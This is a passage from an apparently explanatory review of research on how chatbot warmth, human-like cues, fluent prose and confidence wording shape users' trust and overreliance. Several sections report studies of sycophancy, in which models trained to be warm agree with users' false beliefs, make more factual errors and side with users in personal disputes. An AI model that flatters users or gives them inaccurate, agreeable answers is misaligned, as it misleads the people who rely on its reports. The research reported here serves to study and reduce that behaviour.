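Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but did not increase trust. People found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history, but they trusted it about equally across these topics.

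Warmth raised trust, but nearly all of the increase came between minimal and medium warmth, which added 0.54 points. Going from medium to maximal added about 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. Human-likeness levelled off in a similar way. This suggests that people trust a cold, curt chatbot somewhat less, but that making an ordinarily polite one more affectionate adds little trust.

These results need some caution because, to produce the different versions, Kadambi and colleagues told the model that warmth is associated with "trustworthiness" and "sincerity", and competence with "confidence". The model may therefore have written the warm versions to sound trustworthy as well as friendly, and the competent versions may have sounded more confident. The researchers measured how competent the chatbot seemed, but did not test whether people trusted the more accurate answers.

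Participants also rated the warm versions as slightly more competent, by about 0.4 points, which could explain some of warmth's effect on trust. Because each person tried all nine versions, the differences were probably more obvious than they would be to someone who uses one chatbot at work every day.

### What larger collections of studies add

In a meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025) averaged the results of 25 experiments with 4,525 participants. The experiments compared health chatbots that used techniques such as empathy, humour, talking about themselves or small talk against versions that used them less or not at all. Nearly all the chatbots communicated by text.

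People rated the more sociable chatbots 0.45 standard deviations higher, a small-to-medium effect by the usual guidelines. That average combines trust with liking, satisfaction and perceived warmth, so a chatbot could score well by being pleasant. The effect on use was only 0.11 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. "Use" included whether people intended to use the chatbot again and how much they told it about themselves, neither of which is the same as following its advice.

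Qin and colleagues also judged 11 of the 25 experiments to have a high risk of bias and only one to have a low risk. All 25 had appeared by the end of 2023, so not many can have used anything like a current chatbot. The effect on use was smaller in more recent publications, which would fit Heyselaar's suspicion that people respond socially to a technology mainly while it is new. But Qin and colleagues warn that the studies span too few years to establish a trend.

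Older research on robots and chatbots has similar findings. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples with 11,053 people in total. People who found a machine more human-like also tended to find it more intelligent (a correlation of 0.54) and more likeable (0.53). The correlation with trust was only 0.19, so differences in perceived human-likeness statistically account for less than 4 per cent (0.19 squared) of the differences in trust.

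*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of 146 studies, reports that people generally trust human and artificial partners about equally, even though they see artificial partners as less competent and less likeable. If seeming human were enough to earn trust, people should trust the human partners more. The comparison is an imperfect test, since people have reasons to distrust one another that don't apply to software, such as the risk that a person will cheat out of spite.

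### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different kinds of cues. A voice accompanies every word of a reply, whereas "I" appeared once in an opening phrase that people could skip. Cues can also change one another's effects. According to *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues alone make a text chatbot seem less human, but they make it seem more human when combined with verbal cues or a human identity. An experiment that adds only emojis could therefore get the opposite result from one that adds emojis and a name.

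The chatbot's starting level of friendliness also matters. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 68 per cent of people already found the standard chatbot at least somewhat human-like. The plain version in their second study used the same model, which they describe as having strong social skills by default. Kadambi and colleagues started from a version with minimal warmth, which is probably colder than most commercial chatbots. Both results make sense if trust rises between cold and polite but hardly at all between polite and very friendly, because Kadambi and colleagues covered the lower range and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mostly stayed above it.

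The tasks gave people different reasons to care about accuracy. A chat about food can go well even if the chatbot knows little, and a mistake has no consequences. Questions about biology make it easier to see whether the chatbot is competent. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people were more inclined to check answers about health and medication than answers about travel, with or without the human-like cues. Summarizing a document for a housing association's board differs from these tasks because the employee has the source and is responsible for the result.

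Different measures of trust also gave different results within the same experiment. The voice raised the accuracy ratings of individual answers but left the overall rating of trustworthiness unchanged. Ratings that people give a chatbot right after a pleasant conversation may also reflect their mood, which is less of a problem when they have to risk points worth money.

### Differences between countries

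Effects in different countries can cancel out in an average. In Brazil, the human-like cues increased people's stated trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell among people who used the version with a name, emojis and informal wording but without the added empathy and warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines, expect more of them and notice more quickly when the friendliness seems false.

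These country results are much less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but not a small one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of these comparisons would look significant by chance. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about single countries.

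*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbot adoption, seems to contradict the result from Japan. It reports that anthropomorphism influences trust more strongly in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. But this finding is based on correlations between seeing a chatbot as human-like and trusting it. People in Eastern countries may still dislike a particular attempt to make a chatbot seem more human, as some Japanese participants apparently did. "Eastern" is also a broad category, and users in India and Japan may react differently.

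Countries differ more clearly in how humanlike people find the same chatbot. In the first study, participants from Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated its human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Most research on chatbots has been done in rich Western countries, so it may underestimate how human chatbots seem to much of the world. The ratings do not show whether people elsewhere trust chatbots too much.

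### Does human-like mean trusted?

People who see a chatbot as human-like tend to trust it somewhat more, but the case that adding human-like cues raises trust is much weaker. A voice can make answers seem more accurate, and a chatbot with no warmth at all loses some trust. But in the largest experiment, a name, emojis and extra sympathy did not raise average trust. When researchers varied both warmth and signs of competence, competence had a far greater effect.

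The original worry is still worth taking seriously. The equivalence test ruled out effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more, but a smaller effect could matter when more than a billion people use chatbots. The conversations also lasted only about four or five minutes. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for a year may come to trust it in a way that a short experiment would not detect. The participants were not in a crisis or seeking medical help, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for people who are.

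Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude the opposite, that designers could make chatbots pleasant without much risk in everyday, low-stakes conversations. Their data support this for average trust. Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots, although the authors state that the company had no role in designing or writing the study. Their evidence does not show whether users might trust a friendly chatbot no more than a plain one but check its work less carefully. To detect that, researchers have to observe what people do with a chatbot's advice, as a later experiment on warmth and decisions did.

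The summary's four well-organised paragraphs answered the housing association employee's request and would have looked like competent work. Apparent competence raised trust most in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, so "Happy to help!" was probably not the employee's main reason to trust the summary.

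## How a warm tone affects users' decisions and the model's accuracy

A friendly chatbot could harm the housing association in two ways. The employee might check a friendly summary less carefully than a plain one, or the training that made the chatbot friendly might also have made it more likely to write 43 where the survey has 34. Researchers need different experiments to detect the effect on the reader and the effect on the model.

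Both affect how many errors get through:

share of answers that are wrong and accepted = error rate × P(accept | AI wrong)

The last term is the overreliance rate. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot 1,000 questions. It gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and he accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers. His employer then switches to a warmer model.

| | Error rate | Overreliance rate | Wrong answers accepted, of 1,000 |
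|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| Warmer model makes more errors | 17% | 80% | 136 |
| Warmer model makes Ben less careful | 10% | 90% | 90 |
| Both happen | 17% | 90% | 153 |

If the model makes more errors, Ben passes on 56 more of them, even though he checks as well as before. Researchers would miss this increase if they recorded only his overreliance rate, and they would not see Ben becoming less careful if they tested the model without users.

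### Warmth and the user's decision

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to judge a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. Participants first read an assessment by experts, who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks at the expense of other public services. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before making the decision and rating their confidence again.

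The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used the same prepared arguments with every participant but presented them in one of four styles. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell. Confidence fell 7.16 points less with an assistant that was only warm than with the plain assistant, and 7.06 points less with one that was only tailored. Added together, these effects would make an assistant with both features about 14 points less persuasive, but an interaction between the two offset 11.25 of those points. These figures hold participants' trust in the assistant constant. In an adjusted comparison, the warm,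 tailored assistant was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The separate effects of warmth and tailoring are also uncertain. Both were too small for the study to detect reliably, and neither remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise made people suspect it was trying to persuade them. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained no information about the budget. The experiment did not test these explanations.

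The assistant clearly influenced people's decisions, but unlike their confidence, these decisions did not vary detectably with its tone. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. The researchers detected no difference between the four versions. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected the budget approved it afterwards.

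The budget question had no correct answer, so switching sides was not an error and the study could not measure overreliance. No group read the same arguments on paper, so the study also could not separate the influence of the arguments from that of the assistant. The stakes were low because no participant lived in the city. Participants who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to reject the budget, but they gave those ratings after deciding. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were also more likely to reject it, although they rated the assistant's competence lower.

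An earlier experiment by the same team did use questions with right answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly. One question was which non-primate animals were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants. In half of the conditions, the chatbot answered neutrally, and in the other half it added "Amazing question!", emojis and an offer to explore the subject. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

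When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. The coefficient of 0.72 means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 67 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from odds about 8 per cent higher to odds almost four times as high.

Warmth had nearly the same effect when the chatbot was right, though the coefficient of 0.66 just missed statistical significance. The researchers emphasise the result for wrong answers. But a warm tone may make people agree with the chatbot more whether or not its answer is correct, which would raise overreliance and lower underreliance.

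Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right. This is compatible with more agreement on wrong answers, because each question had three wrong options, and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another. Warmth also did not change how often people consulted other sources. The analysis adjusted for participants' ratings of how difficult each question was for the chatbot, which they gave after answering. If a warm tone affects those ratings, the adjustment could distort the estimated effect of warmth.

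A simple greeting has a much smaller effect. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. Participants saw a question and the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I'm happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's…", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. The agents differed only in that one began half of its replies with a greeting.

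Greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33 per cent on average, but reliance by only 1.68 per cent. The most effective greeting, "I'm happy to help!", raised reliance by only 2.87 per cent. Reliance differed more, by 30 per cent, between groups of participants with different views of the greeting agent's competence. This is a correlation, though, because the researchers varied the greetings and not the competence.

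In two further experiments, Zhou and colleagues varied the context of a reply. People relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I think it's" about 5 percentage points more often when the agent was usually unsure than when it was usually certain. They also relied on moderately confident replies more often in abstract algebra (59.8 per cent) than in law (49.6 per cent). Confidence itself had a much larger effect. People relied on one agent's most confident phrases 95 per cent of the time and on another agent's least confident phrases about 10 per cent of the time.

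Participants never saw the answers, so the game measured how willing they were to rely on an agent in advance. It could not show whether a greeting makes people overlook an error in an answer they can read, as the housing association's employee did.

### Training a model to be warm

Warmth may harm the model's accuracy more than it harms the user's judgement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to sound warmer and compared their answers with those of the original models.

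The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained each model on the rewritten conversations. After two passes through this data, the models produced replies that human raters found warmer than before.

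The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. The rises of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must be for particular models and conditions, since the average for every test is lower.

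In relative terms, errors rose by about 60 per cent on average. If users accepted the same share of wrong answers as before, they would accept about 60 per cent more wrong answers in total.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models will explain that it does not, but a warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack", and go on to treat the myth as plausible.

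Real users often add something about themselves to a question. To imitate this, Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. In some versions they also added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals given the same message.

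| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap was clearly wider for sad users and for users who were already mistaken. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly. An employee who writes "It's been an awful week. Was it 43 per cent with damp?" combines the two riskier conditions, sadness and a mistaken belief.

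### Was warmth the cause?

Additional training in any style can damage a model. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions. The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested cold training on only two models, neither of them GPT-4o.

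Other checks also suggested that warmth caused the rise in errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Accuracy also tended to fall when the researchers used a system prompt, rather than training, to make models warm, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

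Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the comparison needs a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They rebuilt the training data at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on both the unaltered and the warm replies. Both studies used several of the same tests. These are the three models' average scores on the ones for misconceptions, trivia and medical knowledge, calculated from the paper's results:

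| Test | Before training | Unaltered replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical knowledge | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the unaltered replies reduced the models' accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training conversations, which run over several turns, and the tests, which mostly consist of single factual questions. On this account, the models lost some of their ability to answer such questions, and the warm tone contributed little to the drop.

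Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues tested models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In the earlier study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any training of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly from warm training. The large models stayed accurate after cold training on the same conversations, which would be hard to explain if retraining alone caused the loss.

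The comparison with cold models also has a weakness, because Llama-70b became slightly more accurate when trained to be direct and concise. Part of the gap between warm and cold models may therefore come from cold training improving accuracy. Neither study trained large models on unaltered, warm and cold versions of the same replies, which would separate these effects.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user

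The warm models' additional errors on questions containing false beliefs are a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Sycophancy affects both parts of the formula, because the user's mistaken belief leads the model to make an error and also makes the user less likely to question the answer. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people failed to check search results that confirmed their beliefs.

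Suppose 70 of the warmer model's 170 errors match something Ben already believes, and he accepts 95 per cent of those but still 80 per cent of the rest. He would then pass on about 147 errors instead of 136. Multiplying a model's average error rate by a user's usual overreliance rate would therefore underestimate the harm.

People also trust a sycophantic chatbot more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, 804 people imagined themselves as someone who had described a dispute on Reddit and been judged in the wrong by other users. They then read an AI reply that either sided with them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

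The table compares the ratings of people with the sycophantic AI with those of the other group. Performance trust is confidence that the AI is capable and dependable, and moral trust is the belief that it has integrity.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
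| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Trust rose modestly, but people's judgement of the dispute changed greatly. Participants in the first experiment moved away from the Reddit users' verdict, so the result resembles overreliance, although a vote on who behaved badly is a weaker standard than a survey figure.

The second experiment exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of chatbot. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned their actions. A version that weighed both sides might have earned as much trust as the sycophantic one.

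In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the reply, making it either machine-like or intimate and casual, like a close friend's. Style had small effects on moral trust and on whether people would use the AI again, but did not change their view of who was in the right. The AI's position on the dispute mattered far more than its warmth. A formal chatbot that always agrees with users may therefore do much more harm than a friendly one that tells them they are wrong.

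Cheng and colleagues found that replies from 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people's replies did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as 49 per cent for the version of the study published in *Science*. Training models on ratings from users who prefer such replies may make them even more sycophantic.

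### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues tried something similar with 4,803 training examples, chosen to resemble the tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and emotional support.

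Warm training with these examples lowered the three small models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge, compared with about six points with the general conversations. However, many of the examples came from the training portions of the same datasets that supplied the tests, an advantage most developers won't have. The models' empathy scores on a test of counselling replies also rose less, and one model's score fell. The models may have stayed accurate partly because the training changed them less.

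Warm training still made the models less honest. One test compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers under pressure to mislead. After warm training, all three models did 9 to 23 percentage points worse on it, even though the training examples resembled the tests.

Shi and colleagues also trained models to use a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine, a firm one when a user sought agreement and a warm one for emotional support. This improved honesty in all three models compared with uniform warmth. It also made Llama less sycophantic, but only slightly in absolute terms. On a test that forced Llama to choose between agreeing with the user and not, the share of answers in which it did not agree rose from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent. The results on factual questions were mixed, and uniform warmth did as well or better on misconceptions and medical knowledge.

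More recent models have a similar difficulty with instructions. *FIGS* (2026) tests whether a chatbot can avoid sycophancy over a long conversation while still acknowledging feelings that deserve it. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it made seven of them fail to give users appropriate validation significantly more often. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four assistants, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two of them fail in this way more often.

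## How fluent and confident wording sets expectations

A chatbot's summary can look reliable even without a warm tone. If the housing association's chatbot had left out "Happy to help!", the employee would still have received four well-organised paragraphs with no spelling mistakes and no sign of doubt about the 43 per cent figure. Features like these give readers an impression of accuracy before they have checked any figures. That impression may be too favourable for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

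### Easy to read, easy to believe

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information processing fluency. People are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to process, even when the ease has nothing to do with its content.

In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read and others in colours that were hard to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

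A common explanation is that fluency is usually a decent clue to whether a statement is true. People tend to have encountered true statements more often than false ones, and familiar statements are easier to read than new ones. Fluency misleads when something other than familiarity makes a sentence easy to read, such as dark text or skilled writing.

Few of the participants probably knew where Osorno is, so they had little else to go on. An employee who hasn't opened the tenant survey is in a similar position. But a coloured sentence is very different from a board paper. Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 experiment used texts closer to ordinary prose, with either simple or needlessly complicated wording. Readers judged the writer to be less intelligent when the wording was complicated. Neither experiment involved AI, but both suggest that readers credit clear writing with qualities besides clarity.

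Fluent wording probably increases readers' belief in both true and false statements, because a wrong figure is as easy to read as a right one. If so, it increases overreliance and reduces underreliance without helping readers tell which figures are right.

### Polish without effort

Economists call a visible feature a signal of a hidden quality when people who lack the quality find the feature harder to produce. Good prose was a weak signal that the writer had been careful with the figures, until chatbots made such prose effortless to produce.

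Suppose that half of all reports have careful figures. Authors of careful reports polish the prose 80 per cent of the time, and authors of careless ones 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a polished report has careful figures:

P(careful | polished) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If everyone drafted with a chatbot and 95 per cent of both kinds of report were polished, the same calculation would give a 50 per cent chance that a polished report has careful figures, which is what a reader would have guessed without seeing the page. Polish would then be no reason to trust or distrust a report. Readers who hadn't adjusted would still expect careful figures in four out of five polished reports.

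The employee knows that a chatbot wrote the summary, so has less excuse for this mistake than a board member who thinks the employee wrote it. But people may also misjudge work they produced with AI themselves. *Generative Ai In Knowledge Work* (Mayer, Schlögl and Castello, 2026) describes a small preliminary study in which knowledge workers wrote with and without AI. Their confidence in the result and their sense of responsibility for it differed significantly between the two conditions. The researchers call the confidence inflated, which is correct only if the quality did not rise by as much.

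*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) includes data on how people treat finished-looking output in everyday use. "Fluency" in the title means skill at using AI. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, using a Claude model to judge whether each contained any of 11 user behaviours that the company regards as good practice. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table shows how much more or less common some of the behaviours were in those conversations than in the rest.

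| User's behaviour | Difference with an artifact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the output over several turns | +9.7 |
| Asking the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

In artifact conversations, users gave more instructions and did less visible checking. The drop in checking is small but a little surprising, because these conversations also contained more refinement, and people who refined an output were 5.6 times as likely as others to question Claude's reasoning.

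These data are observational, so polish may not be the cause. Anthropic points out that a web page or an app may need less fact-checking than a legal analysis, and that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges. It would have excluded the housing association's employee, who asked once, read the page once and sent it on, so it may miss the least careful users. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to give people the same content in rough and finished forms.

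### From one task to the next

People also judge a chatbot's work on one task by its work on another. This is sensible with colleagues, because a person who can explain a tenancy law clearly can usually copy a percentage correctly. An AI model's abilities are less even. It can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who had seen an AI perform one task often could not predict how it would do on another.

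If people expect AI to have human-like strengths and weaknesses, a mistake on an easy task should alarm them more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and the tool failed on one, three or five of them. It failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

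Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The software drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and wrote an instruction for the tool. Under this rule it is best to bid what the chance is really worth, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain. For someone who cares only about the average gain, that is:

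best bid = $0.50 × P(tool succeeds)

The table compares the bids that the demonstrated success rates would justify with the average bids people made.

| Failures seen, of 10 | Bid justified by the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents when the success rates would justify a 20-cent drop. They also bid well below the justified amount when the tool was good, which looks more like underreliance than overreliance. Some may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted their own ability to write the instruction.

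Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which is not a clear difference. The study could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 cents or more, so a smaller effect remains possible. In a questionnaire, easy failures lowered expectations of AI's usefulness more than hard ones did. This is another case in which attitudes changed without a detectable change in behaviour.

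People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may be an exception. Among participants who had seen five failures on easy diagrams, they bid 9 cents less than those who read or watched something about AI at least weekly. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. The result would fit the idea that people who follow news about AI no longer expect it to fail where a person would.

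Anthis and colleagues suggest that users can tolerate an odd pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. People accept, for example, that a calculator can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, all the failures were at one end of the difficulty scale, which made them easy to learn from. Errors in a chatbot's draft are seldom grouped by difficulty in this way, and swapped digits can appear in any sentence.

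### Confident words

A chatbot can also state how sure it is, and people pay close attention to this when they have nothing else to judge by. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 per cent after "I'm sure it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small gaps between phrases mean little.

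A larger experiment in September 2023 compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. In one of these three groups, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges.

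People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent of the time for those who saw first-person hedges and 78 per cent for those who saw impersonal ones. They also answered fewer questions correctly (64 per cent, compared with 73 and 68 per cent). Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but did not make it seem more human.

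The effect on overreliance becomes clearer when each group's reactions to hedged and unhedged replies are set side by side.

| | First-person group | Impersonal group |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, unhedged replies | 56% | 67% |
| Overreliance, hedged replies | 48% | 52% |
| Underreliance, unhedged replies | 8% | 5% |
| Underreliance, hedged replies | 11% | 17% |

The researchers had placed the hedges on right and wrong answers at random, so the hedges couldn't help anyone identify the wrong ones. They only made people more cautious about any reply that had one. That caution helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong. With a chatbot that is right 95 times in 100, randomly placed hedges would make people reject far more good answers than bad ones. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedges still did worse than people who had no AI, who missed only 35 per cent.

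### What the model computes and what readers infer

A hedge is useful only if it appears where the model is more likely to be wrong, and models compute probabilities that could guide where to hedge. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and the probability of the letter it picks is a measure of its confidence. The user normally sees only the text, not these probabilities.

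In the first set of experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence to measure how much of that information reached readers.

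One comparison used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

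Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of the selected questions right, and people used to better performance had no way of knowing that. The AUC is a fairer test because it does not depend on guessing overall accuracy.

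In a second set of experiments, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". They were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones.

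Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. They compare this with a peer review experiment in which people rated longer reviews as better even though the added length contained no new information. An employee who receives four paragraphs on a tenant survey could also mistake length for accuracy.

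The researchers then simulated a chatbot with honest wording by keeping only the cases where the stated confidence matched the model's actual confidence. Readers' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers did not. They could better tell which answers were doubtful but still didn't know the right ones. The housing association's employee would gain more from a well-placed "I'm not sure of this figure", because they could check the figure against the survey.

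### How well current models express doubt

The models in those experiments are old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't show whether they also express doubt at the right moments. A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four ways to obtain a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of its repeated answers, its verbal hedges and, last, the numbers it gave when asked to state its confidence. Asking a chatbot how sure it is, in per cent, is therefore a poor way to test its answer, although a number sounds precise.

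A hedge might still be useful if a model always used it for the same degree of doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and counted the contradictions:

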